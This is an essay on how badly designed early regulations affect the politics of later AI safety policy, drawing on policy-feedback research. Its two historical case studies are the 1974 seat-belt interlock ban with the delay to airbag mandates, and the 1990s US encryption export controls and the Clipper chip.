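# How badly designed early AI restrictions affect later AI safety policy

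## How one policy changes the politics of the next

AI safety policy is the set of laws, regulations and orders that governments use to try to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most of it is new. Legislators wrote the first rules while the technology was changing quickly and there was little evidence about what works, and some of those rules were badly designed.

Suppose a legislature requires every AI developer to certify that its product can never cause harm. No developer can honestly sign this, small firms leave the market, and the legislature repeals the law after two years. A member then proposes a narrower law that requires only the largest developers to test their systems for a few named dangers. The first law could make this one harder to pass, because the firms now have lobbyists and legislators remember the embarrassment. It could also help the new law pass,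 because the drafters know what went wrong and a government office now employs people who understand the subject.

Political scientists have studied how one policy affects the politics of later ones for decades, mostly in pensions, health insurance and business regulation. They have found reasons to expect that a badly designed early policy could make later ones easier to adopt, and reasons to expect the opposite. Applying their work to AI requires defining two terms. The feasibility of a measure is the chance that legislators enact it, that it survives, and that officials enforce it. Courts may strike down a law that passed easily, and agencies may fail to enforce one that stays on the books for years. A measure is badly designed if it fits its stated aim poorly: it has the wrong target, it imposes duties nobody can carry out, its costs far exceed its benefits, or it leaves no means of correction.

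A law can be unpopular without being badly designed. *Unraveling from Within?* (Oberlander and Weaver, 2015) reports that five years after the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, was passed, 47 per cent of Americans opposed it and 40 per cent favoured it. Yet the number of people without insurance had fallen by about 9 to 12 million in the first year of the law's main coverage provisions. Its opponents still called it a failure. Pralle, in *The Social Construction of Policy Success and Failure*, uses this rhetoric as an example of how political actors construct a policy's success or failure as well as observe it. An opponent's verdict on an AI law is good evidence about its politics but much weaker evidence about its design.

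### Resources, incentives and beliefs

E. E. Schattschneider, an American political scientist, wrote in a 1935 book on tariffs that "new policies create a new politics". He meant that interests and parties shape a policy, and the policy then changes which interests exist and what they want. Political scientists now use the term "policy feedback" for the effect of an existing policy on later politics through the interests, beliefs and institutions it creates. In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, Pierson (1993) sorted the scattered research on policy feedback into work on resources and incentives and work on what people believe.

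Resources and incentives are the easier part to see. A policy hands out money and access and imposes costs, which gives people a reason to organise and sometimes the means. After the American Civil War, Congress paid pensions to Union veterans, and once it had loosened the terms, the veterans organised to demand more. Costs also lead people to organise. The most relevant example for AI is the American regulatory statutes of the early 1970s, which Pierson takes from the political scientist David Vogel. Because these laws covered many industries at once, executives who had seen little in common with one another discovered a shared interest. They founded or revived organisations that spoke for business as a whole, including the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce. If the pattern holds, the breadth of a first AI rule matters a good deal. A rule for the few companies that train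 the largest models gives only those companies a grievance, whereas a rule for everyone who uses AI in hiring or lending also gives one to banks, hospitals and retailers.

Policies also change governments, because officials gain specialised skill by running a programme. Pierson cites John Ikenberry's study of the 1970s energy crisis, when American officials looking for a response found that earlier policy had left them few experts and little operating experience. By the same reasoning, a flawed AI rule that sets up a competent testing office may leave useful expertise behind even after its repeal.

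A policy's effects on people's beliefs are harder to measure. Officials draw lessons from a policy and voters take cues from it, but voters respond only under certain conditions, which Pierson takes from the political scientist Douglas Arnold. They must notice an outcome and be able to trace it to a government action and to someone in government who was responsible. Shoppers may dislike high prices without blaming a tariff, while the manufacturer whose profits depend on that tariff knows which officials to credit. Safety rules are at a disadvantage because their benefit is an accident that did not happen, which nobody notices, while companies can see in their compliance budgets what a particular law costs them.

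Pierson expected policy feedback to matter most in fields where interest groups are not yet established. The first organisations to form gain an advantage that tends to grow, because starting a rival is expensive. AI policy at the start of the 2020s looks like such a field. This is the best theoretical reason to think that its first rules could have effects out of proportion to their content. But Pierson also warned that people could use the term "policy feedback" in place of an argument. The studies available in 1993 showed that feedback can occur, but few showed how often it does.

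Twenty years later, Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* was still guarded, calling the capacity of policies to remake politics "contingent, conditional, and contested". Its example of success is Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, which Congress passed in the 1960s. President Lyndon Johnson invited the leaders of the American Medical Association to the White House, let them believe that the press conference would be about Vietnam, and got them to promise in front of reporters to obey the new law. Johnson could risk the trick because older people would defend their benefits and the public would turn on doctors who refused to treat them. Medicare became so popular that few politicians dared attack it, but it did not lead to coverage for other groups, as some of its sponsors had hoped it would.

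### How a policy can undermine itself

Most of this research concentrated on policies that, like Medicare, strengthen their own support. In 2015 the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described three mechanisms of self-undermining feedback, in which a policy weakens its own support and becomes more likely to be repealed or replaced.

A policy can create opposition to later ones by imposing losses that organised interests did not expect. A group may let a law pass because it misjudges the cost, then use the staff and money it already has to fight once the cost is clear. Several American states passed clean energy laws that fossil fuel companies and electric utilities at first ignored or underestimated. Once the companies understood that the laws could add heavily to their costs and threaten assets they already owned, they mobilised, and some states reversed course. Novel laws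 carry more of this risk because no other jurisdiction has tried them long enough to show what they cost.

Politicians can also appeal to voters who feel a loss more keenly than a gain. President Barack Obama had promised that people who liked their health insurance could keep it. *Forced to Choose, Again*, a book chapter on the Affordable Care Act, recounts that 2.6 million people, or 18.6 per cent of those who had held an individual plan in 2013, then received notices cancelling their plans for 2014 because the plans fell short of the law's requirements. More than 7 million people enrolled through the law's new insurance marketplaces in the same period, and insurers in the individual market had always dropped and changed plans often. But this time a federal statute had ended the plans, so the loss was traceable in Arnold's sense, and Republican leaders had a strong electoral reason to keep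 talking about it.

The remaining mechanism is a wider range of alternatives. People consider only small repairs to a policy until they become dissatisfied with it. They then look further, and their search makes progress if experts outside the established circle have worked out a different approach. Under the American health insurance system before 2010, many workers feared losing their coverage along with their jobs. Massachusetts supplied a working alternative in 2006, when it expanded coverage through existing public and private plans, and national reformers used it as their model. The same mechanism later protected their law, the Affordable Care Act. In 2017 the Trump administration tried to repeal it and narrowly failed, largely because the administration's allies could not agree on a replacement that would keep twenty million or more Americans from losing coverage.

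Oberlander and Weaver stress that feedback of this sort is rarely enough to change a policy. The losers may have to wait for sympathetic politicians to win office, and a disliked policy can persist in a system with as many points of obstruction as the American one. They also list conditions that make the damage worse: concentrated costs that arrive soon after enactment, beneficiaries who are unorganised and gain only a little each, and provisions that a court might strike down. A safety rule for a young industry can easily meet all of these. Feedback can also end part of a policy without ending the whole. Daugbjerg and Bazzan, in *When negative feedback becomes self-undermining*, used the concept to explain the termination of a single instrument of environmental regulation, and losing an instrument may be what affects a later regulator most.

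### Backlash

Self-undermining feedback can be slow and attract little attention, whereas backlash is widely noticed resistance to a policy change or an attempted one. A bill can therefore provoke a backlash without becoming law. Patashnik (2019) observes in *Limiting Policy Backlash* that backlash does not always reverse a policy but does shape the next round of politics.

Patashnik (2023), in *Countermobilization*, traces backlash to policies that impose losses, overreach, or challenge arrangements to which people are strongly attached. The cancelled health plans are an example of loss. Overreach concerns how far the government intrudes, and a plausible example is the American rule of the 1970s that kept a new car from starting until its occupants had buckled up. Attachment need not involve money. SoRelle (2025), in a review also titled *Countermobilization*, points to North Carolina, where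 conservatives lost nothing material from legal protection for transgender people but fought it because they felt that their own standing had fallen.

A backlash requires more than a grievance. In SoRelle's summary of the theory, people need a motive, which comes mainly from the policy's design; the means, such as money, members and organisation; and an opportunity, such as a court or state legislature willing to hear them. The book includes cases without a backlash, such as the bailout of American savings and loan associations. Taxpayers had a motive because the bailout cost them an enormous amount, but Pierson had earlier noted that its legislative history was so tangled that even an angry taxpayer could hardly have known which politicians to blame.

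For AI, this part of the theory predicts that the design of a rule should largely determine whether large technology companies acquire a motive, since they already have ample means and the American system of federal, state and judicial decision-makers gives them many opportunities. Members of the public are in a different position. In *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, Lawrence Jacobs and Suzanne Mettler followed the same Americans over time to see how they responded to the Affordable Care Act. They argue that burdens can produce feedback as benefits do, but that partisanship and distrust of government may offset the policy's effect.

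Patashnik has also tried to measure how common backlash is by coding 1,932 *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2019 that dealt with domestic policy and used the word. The most articles appeared in 1964 (171) and 1966 (131), followed by 2017 (102), 2016 (98) and 2019 (67). In the 1960s, nearly all the backlash concerned civil rights. By the 2010s, it also concerned health care, trade, immigration and many other issues, and in most of the articles the people pushing back were conservatives.

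The series is only a rough indicator, which is how Patashnik presents it. It counts articles, so one long fight over one law can outweigh a dozen short ones, and the five busiest years supply almost 30 per cent of the total. It also depends on reporters using a particular word, which goes in and out of fashion. It misses quiet opposition, such as a trade association getting a bill killed in committee. And because it does not include the number of policies that governments attempted each year, it cannot show how likely a given policy is to provoke a backlash. The spread across subjects is a more believable finding, because a change in journalists' vocabulary would not so easily explain it.

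SoRelle raises a different objection, that the definition of backlash is too wide. Groups that stand to lose money from a policy always lobby against it, and calling this backlash adds little to older theories of interest-group politics. SoRelle suggests keeping the word for reactions to a real or perceived loss of status. Under that definition, an AI company's campaign against an expensive reporting requirement would be ordinary politics. For later AI rules, the label matters less than whether the opposition outlasts the measure that provoked it, because a coalition that dissolves after winning does little to hinder the next bill.

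### Learning from a first attempt

A bad first policy can also improve the next one through policy learning, in which evidence about how an earlier policy worked changes a later one. In a 1974 study of social policy in Britain and Sweden, which Pierson discusses, Hugh Heclo argued that governments "puzzle" over what to do as well as struggle for power. He found that reformers of all parties in both countries began by wanting to replace the hated poor law with something better.

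American reformers saw the Civil War pensions as a scandal of political patronage, and their distrust helped hold back federal social spending until the New Deal of the 1930s. The pensions had thus created both a lobby for their own expansion and opposition to similar programmes.

How much a government can learn depends on how large a change it is considering. Peter Hall, a political scientist whose work Pierson summarises, distinguished changes to a policy's settings, its instruments and its goals. For example, if an AI rule applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, legislators could change its setting by raising or lowering that threshold. They could change the instrument by dropping the threshold and requiring reports of accidents instead. Or they could change the goal, and everything else with it, by trying to promote the industry rather than prevent accidents.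 Hall expected officials and experts to handle the first two kinds of change largely among themselves, and a change of goals to involve parties, the press and the public. Pierson doubted that "learning" was the right word for a change of goals, which takes a great deal of political force.

In 1992 the political scientist Peter May distinguished lessons about which policies work from lessons about how to get them passed. Oberlander and Weaver's account shows that the drafters of the Affordable Care Act learned both kinds. They could learn how a set of policy instruments performed from Massachusetts, where a law was in operation, but they could learn only about tactics from President Bill Clinton's health plan of 1993–94, which never passed. They concluded that Clinton's plan had failed because it disrupted existing insurance and alienated people who were already well covered, so they resolved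 to leave as many of those people as possible in their current plans. This may have helped the law through Congress, but it fitted badly with the law's new minimum standards for those plans, and cancellation notices followed. A lesson in tactics can make the next bill easier to pass without improving its design, and can even make the design worse.

Pierson expected learning to matter most where few people make the decision, the subject is technical, and the task is to draft options rather than choose among them. AI regulation is certainly technical, so there is some reason to hope that definitions and testing duties will improve from one bill to the next. There is much less reason to hope that better drafting will win votes. Pierson cites a study of early unemployment insurance in five American states, which found that Wisconsin acted early partly because it had a network of experienced advocates,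 but that expert support achieved little where the legislature was unwilling.

Learning is also hard to recognise. A policy's record is usually ambiguous, and people tend to find in it what they already believed; Americans drew contradictory lessons from the Vietnam War and still do. A politician who always opposed AI regulation will describe the collapse of a first law as proof that regulation fails. Evidence of learning has to come from changes in the later measure that follow from how the first one performed and that pressure from its opponents would not have produced anyway.

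### Five questions for each case

Opponents may organise against a flawed rule, drafters may learn from it, or both, so its effect on later rules has to be established case by case. Most of that assessment consists of answering five questions.

1. What was badly designed? The standard is the measure's own stated aim, and the evidence should not rest only on the complaints of people who opposed it from the start.

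2. Who lost, and did they organise? An angry industry without an association is a weaker obstacle than a moderately annoyed one with offices in the capital. The useful sign is an organisation or alliance that formed over the first measure and was still active when the next one came up.

3. What legal or institutional trace remained? The worst outcome for a later regulator is a statutory bar, a law that forbids the regulator to use a particular tool again. A court ruling can have a similar effect. On the other side of the ledger are trained staff, technical standards and reporting systems that survive repeal.

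4. What did the next measure look like? It may be narrower because its drafters found a better target, or because the opponents of the first one had grown strong enough to dictate terms. The text alone often fits either story, so the record of how legislators drafted and amended it matters as well.

5. What else could explain it? Party control is the most common rival. Patashnik and Zelizer cite research showing that American laws last longer in their original form when one party held both Congress and the presidency at enactment, and that later changes in the partisan make-up of government affect whether programmes survive. An economic downturn or a well-publicised accident can also move a legislature. And if the same companies were already fighting every proposal before the first rule appeared, its flaws explain little of what happened to the second.

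## The 1974 seat-belt interlock and the delay to airbags

In the autumn of 1973, American dealers began selling cars with an ignition interlock, which kept the car from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Within about a year, Congress had forbidden the government to require the device. The government had also planned to require airbags, or something equivalent, from August 1973, but no such requirement took effect until September 1986. Anger over the interlock explains some of that thirteen-year delay, though probably only a small part.

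### How carmakers came to fit the interlock

The seat-belt interlock and the airbag both came out of Standard 208, a federal rule on protecting car occupants in a crash. A 1966 law had given a new federal agency, now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the power to set safety standards for new cars. Standard 208 at first required only that cars have seat belts. Few people wore them, so NHTSA decided to require "passive restraints", which protect people who do nothing. At the time this meant airbags. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) is the fullest history of what followed. Albaum was an insurance executive who sat on the board of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a leading advocate of airbags. He makes no claim to be neutral, but much of his account is based on White House papers and sworn testimony.

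In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of the Ford Motor Company complained to President Richard Nixon about the cost of safety rules, especially airbags. Nixon's adviser John Ehrlichman later testified that the president told him to have the transportation secretary stop the airbag regulations. That October, after months of negotiation with the carmakers, NHTSA proposed postponing the deadline for passive restraints to August 1975 and letting carmakers fit belts with an interlock in the meantime. NHTSA cited no research on whether interlocks worked because none existed.

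Who chose the interlock is less certain. Ford had promoted it repeatedly that year, but Albaum found no direct evidence that the White House suggested it. Mashaw and Harfst note in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017) that NHTSA opposed the device and included it only after the Ford meeting and the political pressure that followed.

In December 1972 a federal appeals court upheld NHTSA's power to force the development of new technology, but found that the agency had specified its crash-test dummy too loosely for the tests to be objective. The ruling stopped the passive restraint requirement but left the interlock in place, so carmakers had few alternatives to it. General Motors, Chrysler, American Motors and Fiat asked NHTSA to drop the interlock too, warning that unreliable ones would anger customers. The agency replied that this was speculation and that quality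 control was the carmakers' job.

### What happened on the road

The interlock required people to sit down before fastening their belts, so drivers could not get around it by leaving the belt permanently buckled behind them. An alarm sounded if anyone unfastened a belt during the trip.

The interlock raised belt use at first. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) describes a study at 138 sites in and around six American cities, which found 59 per cent of drivers belted in 1974 cars with interlocks, compared with 28 per cent in 1973 cars, which had only a warning light and a buzzer. An NHTSA study of 19 cities found a larger rise, from about 28 to 67 per cent. The difference shrank as owners disconnected the device or found ways round it, often with help from mechanics. By March 1974 NHTSA estimated belt use in interlock cars at about 60 per cent and expected it to fall.

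The agency had little warning of this because it had tested the device only once, in rental cars. Drivers with an interlock wore belts on 56 per cent of trips, and drivers with various buzzers on about 50 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rental customers have little reason to tamper with a car they will return the next day, so the trial could not show how owners would behave. Even so, a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

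Owners complained that the interlock could malfunction and leave them stranded, and newspapers soon ran many such stories. They also complained that even a working interlock stopped them from idling the engine or moving the car a few yards without fastening a belt. By 19 October 1973, weeks into the model year, NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about the interlock and estimated that over 98 per cent were against it.

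The interlock raised belt use more than anything NHTSA had tried before, but it was badly designed in some respects. It slightly inconvenienced drivers on almost every trip, including drivers who already wore belts. NHTSA had also neither tried it on private owners nor planned what to do if they rebelled.

### The 1974 act

In August 1974 the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 for an amendment by Louis Wyman of New Hampshire that banned interlock requirements and would also have prevented NHTSA from making airbags compulsory. Most of the debate concerned stranded motorists and individual liberty, but Wyman also objected to adding $200 to $300 to the price of every new car, which was the carmakers' estimate for airbags. Opponents of airbags had attached their cause to a popular bill. Safety groups and insurers lobbied against the airbag clause and made little effort to save the interlock.

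In June the four large American carmakers had told NHTSA that airbags were unnecessary, in part because the interlock had tripled belt use. By September the heads of General Motors and Ford were calling for the interlock's removal.

The two houses compromised in the Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974, which President Gerald Ford signed in late October. Section 109 barred any federal standard from requiring an interlock or a continuous buzzer, or from accepting one as a way of complying. A buzzer counted as continuous unless it sounded only in the first eight seconds after the driver turned the key. Another section let dealers and repair shops disconnect the interlocks in cars already on the road, but forbade them to disable other required safety equipment.

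The bar on interlocks and long buzzers had no end date, but the restrictions on airbags were milder. NHTSA could still require a restraint other than belts, but it had to hold hearings and send the rule to Congress, which could cancel it within 60 days if both houses voted to. Once one such rule had survived its 60 days, later rules no longer had to go through this procedure.

Although Congress was angry about one kind of safety regulation, it expanded another in the same law, which strengthened NHTSA's power to recall defective cars and required manufacturers to repair them free of charge.

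### From the 1977 rule to the airbag mandate

NHTSA proposed a new passive restraint rule in March 1974, then used the quarrel over interlocks as a reason to postpone a decision. In December 1976 the transportation secretary, William Coleman, decided not to require airbags. He was convinced that they worked, could be built at reasonable cost and would help prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, but he expected the public to reject them and Congress then to cancel the rule. He instead negotiated a voluntary trial in which Ford and General Motors would offer airbags on a few hundred thousand cars.

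Jimmy Carter's new transportation secretary, Brock Adams, abandoned the trial within months. Adams argued that the interlock was a poor guide to how people would react to airbags, because airbags didn't require them to do anything. His rule of June 1977 required passive restraints in large cars from September 1981 and in all cars two years later. Seven minutes after Adams's press conference ended, a congressman introduced a resolution to cancel the rule. A House committee shelved the resolution, and the Senate defeated its own version by 65 votes to 31, so the rule survived the veto procedure that Congress had created in response to the interlock.

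Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 promising relief to a car industry that was losing a lot of money. His administration delayed the rule by a year and then withdrew it that October, ten months before it would have taken effect. The agency reasoned that carmakers would comply by installing cheap automatic belts, which close around the occupant when the door shuts, and that owners would detach them.

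Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual* (1983) the US Supreme Court ruled that withdrawing the rule was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without adequate reasons. The Court held that if automatic belts were the problem, the agency should have considered requiring airbags alone. It sent the matter back to the agency without restoring the rule. The decision is still a leading American precedent that an agency must justify repealing a rule as well as making one.

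Elizabeth Dole, then transportation secretary, issued the replacement in 1984. It let carmakers choose which passive restraints to install, and phased them in from September 1986 to cover all new cars by the 1990 model year. Dole also offered to drop the requirement if states containing two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring people to wear seat belts. The industry set up Traffic Safety Now to lobby for such laws. The laws did not reach the threshold in time, but by 1992 they covered 93 per cent of Americans, and belt use rose substantially. Meanwhile, carmakers found that customers disliked automatic belts and would pay for airbags. In 1991 Congress ordered NHTSA to require airbags specifically, which it did for all new cars from the 1998 model year.

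| Decision | Planned start for passive restraints | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in force in early 1971 | August 1973 | NHTSA postponed it after Nixon intervened |
| October 1971 proposal, adopted 1972 | August 1975 | A court rejected the crash-test dummy |
| March 1974 proposal | Autumn 1976 | Coleman refused to require passive restraints |
| June 1977 rule | September 1981 | The Reagan administration delayed it, then withdrew it |
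| 1984 rule | September 1986 | It took effect |

### How much of the delay the interlock explains

The first two postponements happened before any customer had driven a car with an interlock. The device was a product of the industry's campaign against airbags, so it is hard to treat as a separate cause. The carmakers also did not need the interlock to unite them, because every American manufacturer except General Motors had already challenged the passive restraint rule in court.

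The interlock's influence is clearest between October 1974 and June 1977, and Coleman's decision is the best evidence for it. The notice that opened his inquiry cited the interlock ban as a sign that many people saw limits to the government's role in protecting individuals from themselves. But officials drew different conclusions from the episode. James Gregory, who ran NHTSA during the interlock year, also expected a hostile reaction to airbags from the public and Congress, but in April 1976 he recommended requiring passive restraints for drivers by the 1980 model year. Adams's rule began with 1982 models, so if Coleman had accepted Gregory's recommendation and nothing else had delayed the requirement, drivers would have had the protection about two years sooner.

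Even that two-year delay cannot be blamed entirely on the interlock. The oil crisis had cut sales of the large cars that were easiest to fit with airbags, and the White House had begun to demand that regulators weigh costs against benefits. General Motors had built the capacity to sell 100,000 airbag cars a year but sold about 10,000 in three years. Some observers blamed half-hearted marketing, while a later study for NHTSA attributed the low sales to dealers and wary customers. Either way, Coleman could cite weak demand without mentioning interlocks.

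The interlock does not seem to have turned the public against airbags. In a Gallup poll in the summer of 1977, 46 per cent favoured an airbag requirement and 37 per cent opposed it. A national survey the next year found a two-to-one preference for automatic protection over measures that force people to act, such as interlocks or belt laws. Albaum concludes that Gregory and Coleman both somewhat overestimated public resistance. The backlash against the interlock affected airbag policy mainly because officials expected it to happen again.

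The longest single delay, from 1981 to 1986, came from a change of administration and the litigation that followed, but the interlock contributed indirectly. In 1974 NHTSA wanted automatic belts to have an emergency release, and it counted on an interlock and a buzzer to make people refasten them. Congress then banned both devices as ways of meeting a standard, but the release stayed. The 1974 act therefore helped create the weakness that the Reagan administration gave as its reason for withdrawing the rule. That weakness was probably not the decisive reason, since the administration wanted to help the carmakers anyway and could have required airbags or belts that did not detach.

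Mashaw and Harfst offer a broader explanation, treating the interlock as one episode in NHTSA's retreat from ambitious rules. They attribute the retreat mainly to the courts, where the agency lost six of ten challenges to its rules between 1968 and 1978 but won its main cases about recalls. Congress also encouraged the shift from rules to recalls by banning the interlock and strengthening recalls. Coglianese, a law professor who testified to the Senate in 2013, disputes that NHTSA gave up on rules in the long run, but agrees that its output fell, from an average of 49 final rules a year in 1967–76 to 19 in the following decade. Anger about one device can't easily explain such a large fall across every kind of vehicle rule.

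The interlock affected seat belts much more directly. The reminder that replaced it, a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds, barely increased belt use. In a test with rental cars in Phoenix, 13.1 per cent of drivers with the new reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 per cent of drivers with no reminder. The same test found that a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up would work better, as part of a system that checked that the driver sat down first. Such a light was still legal, but the government did not require it. Thirty years later, the Transportation Research Board found that NHTSA and the carmakers were still wary of any belt technology that drivers might find intrusive.

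Congress did not relax the 1974 restrictions until 2012. The wording before that change, which GovInfo reproduces, was essentially the same as in 1974. The current section of the US Code, *Nonuse of safety belts*, no longer limits buzzers, and it lets NHTSA accept an interlock as one way of meeting a standard, though the agency still may not require one.

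## US export controls on encryption and the Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s American law classed most encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a State Department licence to sell strong encryption abroad. In 1993 the government offered companies a way around the limits, the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls strongly but left the government with a copy of every chip's key. By 2000 the government had dropped the chip and most of the export limits. Later proposals for access to encrypted data have met similar opponents and objections, though Congress did not forbid further attempts the way it had with the seat-belt interlock.

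### The 40-bit limit

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, largely controlled American cryptography, and the most advanced techniques were secret. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress ordered, gives two reasons why officials still restricted encryption exports in the 1990s. They wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, which would make foreign messages harder to read. They also wanted to know what companies were developing, and the controls required every exporter to describe its product to them.

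The State Department could take as long as it liked to decide on a licence for anything on the munitions list. It could refuse on broad grounds of national interest, and no court could review its decision. The Commerce Department, which licensed goods with both civilian and military uses, had to decide within 120 days and could refuse only on specific grounds. In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that mass-market software could go through the Commerce Department if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. The National Research Council could find no "specific analytical basis" for that number and thought it was probably a political compromise. The conditions also set a 512-bit limit on the public keys that two computers use to agree on a secret key. Public keys have to be much longer than ordinary keys to give the same protection.

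A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so there are 2^40 possible keys, or about 1.1 trillion. Each extra bit doubles that number, so there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible 128-bit keys. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used one $83,000 graphics computer to test 830,000 keys a second. At that rate, it could try every 40-bit key in about 15 days. Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested 92 billion keys a second, according to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*.

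| Key length | Possible keys | Full search at 830,000 keys a second | Full search at 92 billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.3 × 10^25 years | 1.2 × 10^20 years |

On average, a search of all possible keys finds the right one halfway through. In *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996) calculated that an attacker with a programmable chip costing about $400 could find a 40-bit key in five hours, at eight cents a key. They also pointed out that encrypting with 128-bit keys takes little more computing than encrypting with 40-bit keys, so companies saved almost nothing by selling weaker encryption.

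The law let Americans use encryption of any strength within the United States. But American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and supporting two versions of a product was expensive, so many sold only the version weak enough to export. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, did sell a strong version in shops, but it had to keep its free version weak because foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the free version because it was easier to get.

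The controls achieved part of their aim. The National Research Council concluded that they had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, because few foreign companies built it into general-purpose software. But the council could not say how much of the delay the controls had caused, because the major powers had their own ciphers and hardly anyone used encryption even in the United States. The controls' worst design flaw was that the limit on the strength of exported encryption stayed fixed while computing power at a given price doubled about every 18 months. Nothing required the State Department to review its munitions list.

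### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls, and officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, and AT&T agreed to use it. In return the government promised to buy a large number of the devices, which sold for over $1,000 each. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer in AT&T's research division at the time, tells the story in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

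The alternative was the Clipper chip, which encrypted each call with a new 80-bit key. At the start of a call, the chip also sent a block of data containing a copy of that key, encrypted with the chip's own permanent key. Two government agencies each held one part of the permanent key, so neither could use it alone. Investigators with a court order could record the call, read the chip's serial number from the block, obtain both parts of the permanent key, and use them to decrypt the key for the call. Officials called this arrangement key escrow.

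Government access depended on callers sending the block of data that held an encrypted copy of the call's key, so a receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had a valid block. But the receiving chip did not have the other chip's permanent key, so it could not check that the copy was genuine. It checked only a 16-bit checksum, a number that the sending chip computed from the rest of the data. In 1994 Blaze found that this checksum was too short. It had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one that contained no usable key. The user could then use strong encryption designed by the NSA without giving the government access.

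The *New York Times* reported the flaw on its front page. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency responsible for the standard, replied that the design had met its basic objective. To reassure the public, NIST (1994) also stressed that the chip was voluntary. This was another weakness, because criminals had no reason to choose a telephone that the government had announced it could tap. Law-abiding customers had little reason to choose one either, since they could increasingly get encryption from cheap software, while Clipper required special hardware. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the chip.

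A longer checksum would have made Blaze's trick impractical, but it would not have given anyone a reason to buy the device. It also would not have protected the government's store of keys, which would have become more valuable to thieves and foreign spies as more people used the system.

### Who fought the controls

Software companies were fighting the export rules before Clipper appeared. Shortly after 1991, Bill Gates of Microsoft and Jim Bidzos, head of the cryptography company RSA Data Security, spent a day planning how to overturn them. In June 1993 the Software Publishers Association counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones, and argued that the controls were driving customers to foreign suppliers. A presidential advisory committee later reported that German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli companies had gained business because of American policy.

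Civil-liberties groups objected to key escrow because it required people to trust every future government with their keys. They could point to the prominent case of Phil Zimmermann, a programmer who had released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy. Zimmermann claimed to have shared it only with Americans, but it soon spread abroad, and in 1993 the US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation into its export. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. The program's spread had shown how hard it is to stop software at a border. Governments that try to control the export of AI model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, face the same problem.

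Other programmers challenged the controls in court. Daniel Bernstein wrote a short program that turned a mathematical function that people could legally export into an encryption tool that they could not. After the State Department refused permission for several years, Bernstein sued in February 1995 with the EFF's support. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code, the text programmers write to create software, is speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Patel later held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech before publication, partly because they gave officials too much discretion, with no time limit for decisions and no review by a court.

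Peter Junger, a law professor, sued in August 1996 for the right to teach an encryption program to classes that might include foreign students. Another plaintiff, Phil Karn, had asked to export a disk containing source code from a textbook that had already sold over 1,500 copies overseas. The State Department refused, and a judge in Washington dismissed his case as a political question.

The courts have never fully settled how far the government may regulate code. A federal appeals court upheld Patel's ruling in May 1999 but withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they did. In April 2000 another appeals court held, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code, and sent the case back to the trial judge. Similar free-speech claims have returned in disputes over AI laws.

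### The retreat, 1996 to 2000

The National Research Council's study called existing policy "not adequate" for an information society and judged that encryption would inevitably spread in the long run. It recommended relaxing the export controls gradually and leaving domestic use unrestricted. Thirteen of its 16 authors had security clearances, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without the classified details. That made it harder for officials to answer critics by appealing to secret evidence.

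The Clinton administration still wanted key escrow, but in July 1996 it proposed that private companies hold the keys instead of federal agencies, and began to call the idea "key recovery". In October Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to develop products with key recovery. They would have to renew their licences every six months and show progress. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work on such products, and it grew to more than fifty. It is unclear how many of them seriously intended to develop key recovery. Bidzos, whose company had joined, attacked it in the *New York Times* in September 1997.

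That November President Clinton moved encryption for civilian use from the munitions list to the Commerce Department. The transfer gave exporters a more predictable process, but Patel found the new rules even less protective of speech than the old ones. The administration made larger concessions later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, in 1998 it relaxed the limits on 56-bit products and eased its key recovery requirements. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. The implementing rules followed in January 2000.

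The best evidence on why the administration gave in comes from *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, for which Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people involved, including former officials of the NSA, the White House and the Commerce Department. Most thought the decisive argument was that foreign customers would not buy American products if the American government held the keys. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, could not recall the court cases coming up in its policy papers, and described Zimmermann's program as "background noise". In 1997 the European Commission rejected key escrow, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of 29 mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it. Both decisions weakened the American case that other countries would adopt compatible systems.

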